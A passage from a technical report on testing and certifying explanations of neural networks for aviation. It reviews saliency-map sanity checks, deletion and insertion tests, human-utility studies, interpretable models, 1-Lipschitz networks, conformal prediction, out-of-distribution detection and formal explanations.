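EVA has a looser connection to DEEL than the other image methods because its paper has no acknowledgement of the project after the conclusion, unlike the Sobol, HSIC and CRAFT papers. Influenciae uses the training data, so it can help engineers find wrong labels that no map of the input image would reveal.

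An investigation would probably need several of these methods. If a detected runway jumped sideways for three seconds, HSIC could show which region of the recorded frames mattered during the jump. CRAFT could then suggest whether the network had responded to a reflection or a road, and Influenciae could identify training images that may have led it to do so. The investigator would still have to confirm the suspected cause by rerunning the network on altered frames. HSIC requires only a working copy of the network, but CRAFT also requires access to its internal activations. Influenciae requires the training data, so the manufacturer would need to have kept that data as well as the model.

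## How can an explanation be tested?

An attribution map can look convincing but be wrong about the model. If a map for a runway detector highlights the painted threshold markings, an engineer is likely to believe it, because pilots look at the same markings. But there is no known correct answer to check the map against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who already knew what mattered to the network would not need to estimate it.

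Agreement with human judgement is a poor test of an explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a network that labels an image as a car because of the road. An accurate saliency map would highlight the road, but a test based on the outline of the car would give the map a lower score for doing so.

The main criticism of post hoc explanations is therefore that people tend to accept the ones that confirm what they expected, whether or not they match the network. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) warn in *How Good is your Explanation?* that some methods seemed useful to experimenters but did not reflect how the network behaved. In certification, a misleading map could be worse than none, because an engineer who sees the threshold markings highlighted may stop looking for a motorway beside the runway.

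### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) investigated this worry experimentally in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noticed that the maps from some popular methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain a network's answer. They therefore tested whether each method's maps change when the network changes.

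In the first test, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer until none of the learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. At each step they recalculated the map for the same image and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

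In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Its maps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Effect of randomising | Result |
|---|---|---|
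| Simple gradient | Maps changed substantially | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Maps changed | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back) | Maps hardly changed with random weights, and still highlighted the digit with random labels | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of the previous two) | Maps hardly changed with random weights | Failed |
| Integrated Gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Shape of the object stayed visible, but positive and negative scores changed | Mixed |

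The mixed result shows that judging a map by eye can be misleading. Integrated Gradients in effect multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradient is noise. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after several steps of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst shown a map from a network trained on random labels could mistake it for a genuine one.

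Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute what a failure means, arguing that the choice of images influenced the results. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may respond to it, and accurate maps of the trained and untrained networks could look alike. They designed tasks in which the maps ought to differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. With the trained network, both the simple gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso. With an untrained network, both methods highlighted both photographs, so Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

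*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further problems. The usual measure of similarity is close to its minimum for two unrelated maps, so a method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and an accurate map will leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In a separate test that hid parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation clearly did better than the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of what the sanity checks suggest.

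Neither team disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. They mainly object to ranking methods by how much the maps change, or to rejecting a method on this test alone. The checks are still worth doing as a minimum, because they take little computation and a map that stays the same after complete randomisation would be hard to justify. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to object detectors, which are closer to what a camera-based landing aid would use.

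### Deletion and insertion

A map can depend on the model and still pick out the wrong pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests to check whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really affect the output. For deletion, the engineer:

1. divides the image into pixels or regions and ranks them by their value in the map
2. records the network's score for the complete image
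3. covers the highest-ranked region, runs the network again and records the new score
4. continues down the ranking until the whole image is covered
5. plots the score against the share of the image covered, and calculates the area under the curve

A small area is better. For insertion, which starts with a blank or heavily blurred image, a large area is better.

The invented example below has four regions: threshold markings, centreline, grass and sky. Map A ranks them in that order, while Map B ranks them grass, markings, sky, centreline. The numbers are the network's scores for "runway".

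| Regions covered or added | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The deletion area for map A is ((0.90 + 0.05)/2 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.05)/4 = 0.26. Map A is better on both tests. Map B does worse mainly because it ranks the grass first, and covering the grass hardly changes the score.

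A runway detector also outputs positions, so a single class score isn't enough to test an explanation of its output. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) compares the original detection with the detector's output for the partly covered image, and measures how quickly the two stop matching. For a landing aid, an engineer could measure how far each runway corner moves.

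### The problem with masked images

The network has never been trained on photographs with grey holes in them, so its score may drop because the engineer has removed important information or just because the image now looks strange.

To measure how large this effect can be, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the useful information, and missing information caused only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost.

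The way the pixels are covered can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first region added to a plain background is oval, the network may label it a balloon. To reduce this effect, they use a blurred background for insertion. They use a constant colour for deletion because a good network can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. An explanation method that internally uses the same colour as the test has an unfair advantage.

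Researchers have tried several remedies:

| Remedy | How it helps | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the damaged images (ROAR) | The network gets used to the damage | The retrained network is a different one |
| Fill gaps with noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels (ROAD) | The gaps are harder to recognise | It works only for images |
| Cover only a small part of the image | The image stays closer to a normal one | It tests only the top of the ranking |

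Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain". They removed the highest-ranked pixels from all training and test images, trained five new networks and measured their accuracy. On three large collections of photographs, the simple gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients were no better than a random ranking. Only two variants, which combine the maps for many noisy copies of an image, did clearly better than the random ranking.

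That result was damaging for popular methods, but ROAR has its own faults. If the same information appears in two places, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another problem, identified in earlier work, in which the retrained network learns to recognise the class from the mask, for example from a grey patch in the shape of a runway. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR scores partly reflect the structure of the data, and that ranking methods by these scores alone can be misleading.

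For certification, the main problem with retraining is that it changes the network. The applicant has to explain the frozen network that will fly, and a retrained one may have learned to use other features. Testing the original network with small changes to the image is therefore more relevant. Similarly, Novello and colleagues prefer deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results after changes to only 10%, 20% and 30% of the image.

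Engineers who know the application can often choose a better replacement than a grey mask. To test whether a detector relies on a motorway, they could cover the road with grass from the same photograph. The altered image would still look realistic, so any movement of the predicted runway corners would be easier to interpret.

### Stability and consistency

Some variation in explanations comes from the explanation method, for example when it uses random masks. An applicant can measure this variation by repeating the calculation on the same image. It is harder to tell whether the explanation would stay much the same if the developers had trained the network on slightly different data.

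Fel and colleagues, in work credited to DEEL, developed two measures for this. They split the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. For each image, they compared the map from the network trained without that image with those from the other four. The distance between two maps is 0 if they rank the pixels identically and 1 if their rankings are unrelated.

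The distances go into two groups. If both networks classified the image correctly, their maps should be similar, but if only one did, the maps should differ, since the same reason cannot account for two different answers. Pairs in which both networks were wrong are left out.

The first measure, mean generalisability (MeGe), uses only the first group:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance when both networks are correct)

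If three such pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and MeGe is 1/1.2 = 0.83. A value close to 1 means the explanation hardly depends on whether a particular image was in the training data.

The second measure, relative consistency (ReCo), describes how well a single threshold separates the two groups:

ReCo = best value, over all thresholds, of (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of distances at or below the threshold that belong to the first group, and *b* is the share of distances above it that belong to the second. If the second group in the example has distances of 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.3 separates the groups perfectly and ReCo is 1. If the second group's distances are 0.15 and 0.6 instead, 0.3 is still the best threshold, but *a* is 3/4 and ReCo is 0.75.

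To check the measures, Fel and colleagues damaged networks by adding noise to their weights or training them with some wrong labels. Both measures fell as the damage increased. A common faithfulness score did not, because it only measures whether the map matches the network, even if the network is bad. This fits EASA's view that learning assurance must come before explainability.

ReCo scores depend on the type of network as well as the explanation method. On small photographs, the ReCo of simple gradient maps rose from 0.15 for an ordinary network to 0.81 for one whose output cannot change faster than its input. Most other methods also improved, but Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

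Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. An edge detector would get a perfect MeGe score because it produces the same map whichever network is used. ReCo would reveal this problem because the distances between maps would be zero in both groups. Both measures also need five trained networks, so they assess the training process more than the single network that goes on the aircraft.

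Even repeatable maps may fail to explain what researchers want to know. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Maps from the better models were usually stable when the researchers retrained the same type of network. The researchers still concluded that good predictions had not revealed which cues people use. One group of networks had mainly tracked image quality, so its maps were of limited relevance.

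### Can people predict the model?

The tests described so far do not involve the person who has to use the explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), another study credited to DEEL, measured whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. The DEEL white paper defines understanding similarly, as the ability to infer a system's behaviour without experiments.

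Participants studied five images, each with the network's answer and, for most participants, an attribution map. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images. They did this three times, with new examples each time. Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the prediction step because participants could have read the answer off a map without learning how the network works.

They define the usefulness of an explanation method after *K* examples as

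Utility-*K* = (accuracy of people who had explanations) / (accuracy of people who had none)

and combine the values from the three sessions into one utility score. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. If people predict correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, the score is 1.25.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups received maps from different methods and one received no maps. The last was a control group, whose maps highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network. This group shows whether any coloured picture would help, for example by making people pay more attention.

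The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and paid each $1.40 for five to eight minutes. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a hidden attention check, which left 242, 240 and 241 people in the three tasks.

In the first task, the network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, so participants had to find out which fine details it used. In the third, it often confused two species of fox, and participants had to understand its mistakes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so people who named the correct animal would score only 50%.

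| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Simple gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

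An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. By the last session of the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people without maps. But Grad-CAM did not help significantly with the leaves, where the simple gradient did best despite doing badly with the huskies. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a network that uses the background, while fine maps suit one that uses the veins or edge of a leaf.

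No method helped with the foxes. This is the most worrying result for certification, because accident investigators have to explain errors.

Faithfulness scores did not predict which methods would be useful. Colin and colleagues compared utility with deletion scores across all three tasks and found a weak relationship that may have been negative. In the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Insertion and a third faithfulness score predicted utility no better. An applicant therefore can't use a good deletion score as evidence that engineers will understand the model. The results don't show that faithfulness harms understanding, because six methods and three tasks give only 18 points to compare.

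The researchers think the maps failed with the foxes because they show where the network looked but not what it found there. If both foxes' ears are highlighted, people still don't know whether the shape or the colour of the ears mattered. To test this, the team measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and utility was generally lower when they looked more alike. Integrated Gradients was an exception, because its highlighted leaf regions were as similar as the most similar fox regions, yet its maps helped significantly with the leaves. Concept methods such as CRAFT try to show what the network found in the highlighted regions.

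The participants were lay people with 15 examples and a few minutes, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. An engineer with a week and a working copy of the network could test ideas that the participants had no way to check. The fox result therefore doesn't prove that maps are useless to investigators, but an applicant who says they are useful should have to show it.

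Testing with people cost only about $50 per method and task in this study, though pilots and engineers would cost far more. Some researchers replace the people with a second network. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), an explanation counts as good if it helps the second network copy the first. This saves money, but a network may learn from patterns that no person would notice.

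### Do newer methods do better?

Recent methods often do better on the scores that their developers report, but there is no common test to show whether they are better. Evaluations have become more careful. *READ* (2026), on a type of network for video, combines insertion and deletion, removes parts of the input in two ways, randomises the weights and includes controls that ignore the content of the video. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD and removes pixels both from most to least relevant and from least to most.

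The two studies also show how hard it is to compare results. For its main deletion score, *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high score is good, whereas in the original test a low score is good. It computes this score only on correctly classified images. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but an investigator cares most about the images the network got wrong.

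Some gains are small or involve a trade-off. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), the new method's deletion curve falls to zero about as fast as that of simple occlusion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) compares explanation methods for networks that label every part of an image. The method with the best deletion results was the least stable, while a faster gradient-based method was the most stable. Combining the two approaches gave better deletion results than the gradient-based method in all 17 runs, but it was slower. The ranking on insertion differed from the rankings on both deletion and stability.

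Developers can also train an explanation method to score well on a test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a method on approximations of the deletion and insertion scores. This is a sensible way to produce faithful rankings, but good scores on those same tests are then weaker evidence that the method is faithful, just as a network's training accuracy is weak evidence of how it will perform on new data. An authority would want results from a different kind of test.

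All of these scores are automated, and the results with the huskies, leaves and foxes suggest that a method with better scores is not necessarily more useful to people.

### What an authority could ask for

For EXP-17, EASA's objective on valid explanations, the research suggests six things that an applicant could reasonably show.

| What the applicant shows | Possible evidence | Is there an agreed test? |
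|---|---|---|
| The explanation depends on the trained model | It changes clearly when the weights or training labels are randomised | Established check, no agreed pass mark |
| It matches what the model computes | Deletion and insertion results, compared with a random ranking and an edge detector | Common procedure, no agreed way to cover pixels and no pass mark |
| Its specific claims are true | The output changes as expected when the named factor changes | Simple for numerical inputs, no agreed procedure for images |
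| It can reveal faults | It exposes faults that someone has planted in copies of the model | No agreed set of faults |
| It is repeatable | It stays similar across repeated calculations and almost identical inputs | Several measures, none agreed |
| It helps the intended recipient | Recipients predict the model's behaviour better than a control group | Published procedure, not yet adapted to aviation |

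An authority could already require the first test as a minimum. The second is routine in research, but its result depends heavily on how the pixels are covered, so an applicant should cover them in at least two ways and report every result. The applicant should choose the pass mark for each test before seeing the results.

The third item is the most useful for explanations shown to pilots. If a diversion assistant says it ranked an airport low because of crosswind, a tester can set the crosswind to zero and run the assistant again. If the ranking doesn't change, the explanation was probably false, or at least incomplete, since another factor might have been enough to keep the airport's ranking low. A computer can repeat this test for thousands of simulated diversions. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 explanations are false, the applicant would need about 300 randomly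 chosen cases with no failures.

Tests with planted faults probably give the best evidence for image networks, because the tester knows what a correct explanation should show. Yona and Greenfeld could tell which maps were right because they had designed the task. An applicant could likewise train a copy of a runway detector on images in which a motorway always runs beside the runway, confirm that the copy relies on the motorway, and give the copy's maps to engineers who don't know about the fault. A second group should receive maps from a sound copy, so the authority can also see how often engineers report a fault that isn't there.

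The applicant and the authority would need to negotiate which faults to plant. An applicant has an incentive to choose obvious ones, and a method that reveals one detector's reliance on a motorway may miss another's reliance on the colour of the grass. The authority could choose some of the faults itself and keep them secret until the test.

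## Can a model be built so that it needs less explaining?

Even after extensive testing, an applicant may not be sure that a post hoc explanation matches the model. Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a model that people can follow directly. Alternatively, they can keep the neural network but design it, or add to it, so that they can prove something useful about its outputs. DEEL has worked mainly on the second option. Some approaches give a reason for an output, while others only indicate how far to trust it.

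| Approach | Why this output? | Can this output be relied on? |
|---|---|---|
| Model understandable by construction | Yes, from the calculation itself | Only if tests show that the model is accurate |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Partly, through clearer gradient maps | Small input changes can't alter the decision, but it may still be wrong |
| Conformal prediction | No | Yes, at a chosen error rate, on average |
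| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | No | Less so if the input is unlike the training data |
| Formal explanation | Yes, as a set of inputs that forces the output | Only against the input changes that the proof covers |

### The case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow them. Like the DEEL white paper, it points out that a complete explanation could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

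An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reason for them. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, many airlines fly only a few aircraft types, so a simple model that imitates a network for predicting climb rate might use the airline's name when the network uses the aircraft type.

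Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations of a whole model. A narrower claim can be exactly true even if it leaves out most of the model. For example, engineers might prove that no change in crosswind would move a particular airport up a diversion assistant's ranking. Rudin also accepts that post hoc explanations can find faults. She describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, and thinks that even a post hoc explanation of a black box would have exposed the problem.

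### Does an understandable model cost accuracy?

Rudin rejects the common assumption that a more complicated model is more accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities such as age or temperature. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

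Her best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. (COMPAS is a formula designed by experts, so this is not a comparison with a neural network.)

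Rudin suspects that good simple models are common. If many different kinds of model reach nearly the same accuracy on a dataset, at least one may be simple enough to understand. A simple version of the climb-rate model seems plausible, since its inputs are quantities such as mass, temperature and altitude. An applicant could test this by training both a neural network and a short set of rules and comparing their errors.

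The argument is weaker for camera images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. A short rule about a few pixels would be useless, because the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. Performance also varies more between kinds of model on images, so there is less reason to expect a simple model to be among the best.

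For images, Rudin proposes the prototype network. During training, it selects parts of training images as prototypes, or typical examples, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new image, it compares parts of the image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

The similarities are part of the calculation, so the explanation is faithful in that sense. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and a person may not know whether it matched two patches by colour, shape or texture. Even the caption to Rudin's sparrow example says only that one prototype "seems to consider" the abdomen and leg. The evidence is also from 2018, and an applicant would have to repeat the comparison with current image models.

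Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. None of EASA's explainability objectives requires this comparison, but an authority could reasonably ask for it. It would take little work for a model with a dozen numerical inputs and would show how much accuracy the applicant gains by using a network that is harder to explain.

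### Networks with limited sensitivity

In an ordinary neural network, a tiny change to the input can cause a large change in the output. A 1-Lipschitz network rules this out. For any two inputs *x* and *z*, its output *f* satisfies

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ ‖*x* − *z*‖

The right-hand side is the Euclidean distance between the inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values. The output therefore can't change by more than the input does.

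This gives a certificate for every decision. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of *f*, and an image scores 0.3. The decision can change only if the score falls by at least 0.3, which requires a perturbation of Euclidean size at least 0.3. Engineers can read this limit from the score without further calculation.

The limit can be very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, a single value could change by 76 of the usual 255 brightness steps under a limit of 0.3. But brightening every value by one step is a perturbation of size 1.5, five times the limit. The certificate therefore covers slight sensor noise much better than a change in daylight. It also doesn't show that the original decision was correct.

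DEEL's deel-lip library builds such networks by limiting each layer. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, used the library to study how the restriction affects explanations. They credit DEEL and trained their two-class networks to minimise

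E₋[*f*(*x*)] − E₊[*f*(*x*)] + λ E[max(0, *m* − *y f*(*x*))]

E₋ and E₊ are the average scores for the negative and positive classes, and *y* is the correct class, −1 or 1. The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. The last term penalises any example that is on the wrong side or has a score within the margin *m*, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

The first part of this formula comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, it means pairing images from the two classes so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for an ideal network, the gradient gives the direction between an image and its partner. If the classes are far enough apart, following the gradient for a distance equal to the score also leads to the nearest point where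 the decision changes. The gradient then shows what would have to change in the image to reverse the network's answer. Real networks only approximate this ideal.

The team compared gradient maps from constrained and ordinary networks. They measured fidelity by replacing groups of pixels with noise and correlating the drop in the score with the importance the map had given those pixels, where a higher correlation is better. They measured instability by comparing the maps for nearby inputs, where a lower value is better.

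| Images | Fidelity, 1-Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, 1-Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Faces (moustache or not) | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The simple gradient maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks were more faithful than any of the five types of map tested on the ordinary networks. This agrees with the earlier DEEL finding that such networks give much more consistent gradient maps. But a correlation of 0.24 is still low, and the improvement for cats and dogs was small. The constraint also reduced the fidelity of Grad-CAM on ImageNet from 0.046 to 0.029.

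Serrurier and colleagues also compared the maps with the parts of ImageNet pictures that people consider important. The maps from their networks matched people's choices better than those of more than 100 other networks. They take this as a sign that their networks rely less on misleading cues. But agreement with people is a poor test of whether a map faithfully shows what the network used.

The constraint reduced accuracy from 98% to 96% on cats and dogs, and from 75% to 67% on ImageNet. A constrained network with twice as many parameters reached 70%. Serrurier and colleagues call the accuracy comparable, but the ImageNet drop to 67% means about a third more errors. Training also took three to six times as long, although running the finished network took about as much computation as before. An applicant would find it hard to justify that many extra errors in exchange for a clearer map, unless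 the certificate also removed a more dangerous kind of failure.

### Ranges with a known error rate

Conformal prediction adds a range to a model's output and guarantees how often the true value will fall inside it. The method works with any trained model and needs only calibration cases that the developers did not use for training. IRT Saint Exupéry lists PUNCC as DEEL's library for conformal prediction.

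Suppose engineers want a climb-rate model to give ranges that miss the true rate at most 10% of the time. They run the model on 99 calibration flights and record the size of each error, then sort the errors from smallest to largest. The general rule is to take the error in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *n* is the number of calibration cases, α is the target error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that is 310 feet per minute and the model predicts 1,800 for a new flight, the range is 1,490 to 2,110.

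The proof relies on ranking the new flight's error, which is still unknown, together with the 99 others. If the new flight comes from the same population as those flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the threshold. This holds however the model works and however good it is, although a poor model gets wider ranges.

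The guarantee holds only on average over all flights. If 5% of flights are turboprops, the ranges could contain the true rate for 94% of the other aircraft but only 14% of the turboprops, and still reach 90% overall. A controller handling a turboprop would be badly misled. Engineers can calibrate each aircraft type separately, but they need enough flights of each type and have to know in advance which groups matter.

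The 90% success rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration flights, the true success rate of the finished system typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, because the engineers may happen to draw unusually easy or difficult flights. With 999 flights, the typical difference is about 1 point.

The guarantee fails if new cases do not resemble the calibration cases. This could happen after an airline introduces a new aircraft type, or if all the calibration flights took place in summer. The guarantee also fails if developers trained the model on the calibration flights, because its errors on those flights would then be too small. Successive video frames are unsuitable as calibration cases because they are not independent.

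Very low error rates need a lot of data. For a target of 1 in 100,000, *k* is larger than *n* if there are fewer than 99,999 calibration cases, and the method can only return an unlimited range. Conformal prediction is a good fit for EASA's objective on indicating confidence, but it does not overcome the limits of testing. It also does not explain the prediction or the width of the range.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

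A model can be confident about an input that is unlike anything in its training data. DEEL's Oodeel library is designed to detect such inputs for already trained image classifiers, without changing the network.

One common method of this kind compares the network's internal activations. Suppose a network distinguishes drones from birds. The engineer runs the training images through it and stores each image's activations from a late layer as a list of numbers. For a new image, the software computes the same kind of list, measures its distance to, say, the tenth-closest stored list, and raises an alert if that distance is above a threshold. The network has to label a hot-air balloon as a drone or a bird, but the balloon's activations might be far enough from the stored ones to raise the alert.

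The engineer can set the threshold so that 95% of new images of familiar objects fall below it. At ten images a second, the remaining 5% would cause 1,800 false alerts an hour. A higher threshold causes fewer false alerts but misses more unfamiliar objects. Conformal prediction can limit the rate of false alerts, just as it limits errors in a climb rate, but it can't limit the rate of missed alerts, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar.

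The method also depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If the network mainly uses outlines, a bird-shaped kite may produce almost the same activations as a real bird and trigger no alert. Familiar inputs can cause errors too, for example when a drone and a bird look alike at long range. An alert warns the end user to be careful with the output, but doesn't show what is unusual about the image or why the network produced that label.

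### Explanations with a logical guarantee

A formal explanation gives a reason that engineers can prove is enough to produce the output. Marques-Silva, a leading contributor to this field, surveys it in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). *THEME 6* (2020), from DEEL's institute ANITI, lists his research chair and DEEL's certification workgroup in the same programme on certifiable AI.

An abductive explanation is a set *S* of input features whose values force the output. If *x* is the input, then for every other allowed input *x*′:

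if *x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ for every feature *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different output.

For example, suppose a diversion assistant rejects an airport if its runway is too short, or if the crosswind is high and the runway is wet. One airport has all three problems. The short runway alone forces the rejection, so it is an abductive explanation. High crosswind together with a wet runway is another. Both explanations are minimal, since neither crosswind nor a wet runway would be enough alone, but the first is the smallest possible because it has only one condition.

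The assistant would accept the airport only if the runway length changed along with either the crosswind or the wetness. These two pairs are the contrastive explanations. In any model, every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one, so software can use one kind to find the other. A pilot might prefer the contrastive explanations, because they show that waiting for the wind to drop won't help.

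Marques-Silva uses the same logic to criticise models that others call interpretable. For example, a decision tree might first test whether a runway is wet and then, on both branches, reject it if it is too short. The path for a short, wet runway contains two conditions, although its length alone is enough to reject it. He reports that real paths can contain many such unnecessary conditions. Rudin's preferred models may therefore also need some explaining, but software can quickly remove the redundant conditions from a tree.

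He also criticises SHAP, a popular method that scores each feature by its average contribution to an output. In his example, the first of three features determines the output by itself and the other two are irrelevant. SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the others −0.0625 and −0.25. The two methods measure different things, since SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features. But an investigator who used the scores to identify which inputs determined the result would blame the wrong ones.

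*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes abductive explanations as well suited to aerospace applications that require formal certification, because they rest on logic rather than statistical correlation. However, the guarantee only concerns the model. If a network has learned to rely on a motorway, the proof may show that the motorway forces the output, but engineers still have to recognise that as a fault.

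### How large a model can they handle?

The basic method starts with every feature fixed. The software releases one feature at a time and uses a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, to check whether the output could now change. If it could, the software fixes the feature again. These checks are quick for decision trees and some other simple models. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. The method also needs one check per feature, so a four-megapixel image would need four million checks, which would take 46 days at one second each.

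Researchers usually make the problem easier by considering only small changes to the features that are free to vary. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) also frees many pixels at once. Like EVA, it calculates limits on the network's output, but it keeps the logical guarantee. The work involved Airbus, IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and credits DEEL.

Two pixels that are each irrelevant alone can matter together, so FAME adds up their worst possible effects. Suppose the network's answer has a safety margin of 10, and three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 7 and 3. FAME can release any two of them, but not all three, because their combined effect could reach 12. After each round, it recalculates the limits for the remaining pixels.

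On a small network for handwritten digits, an exact method called VERIX+ took 57 seconds and returned 160 of the 784 pixels on average. When FAME was used for the first part of the computation, the time fell to 34 seconds and the explanation shrank to 114 pixels. These averages exclude images for which no allowed change could alter the network's answer.

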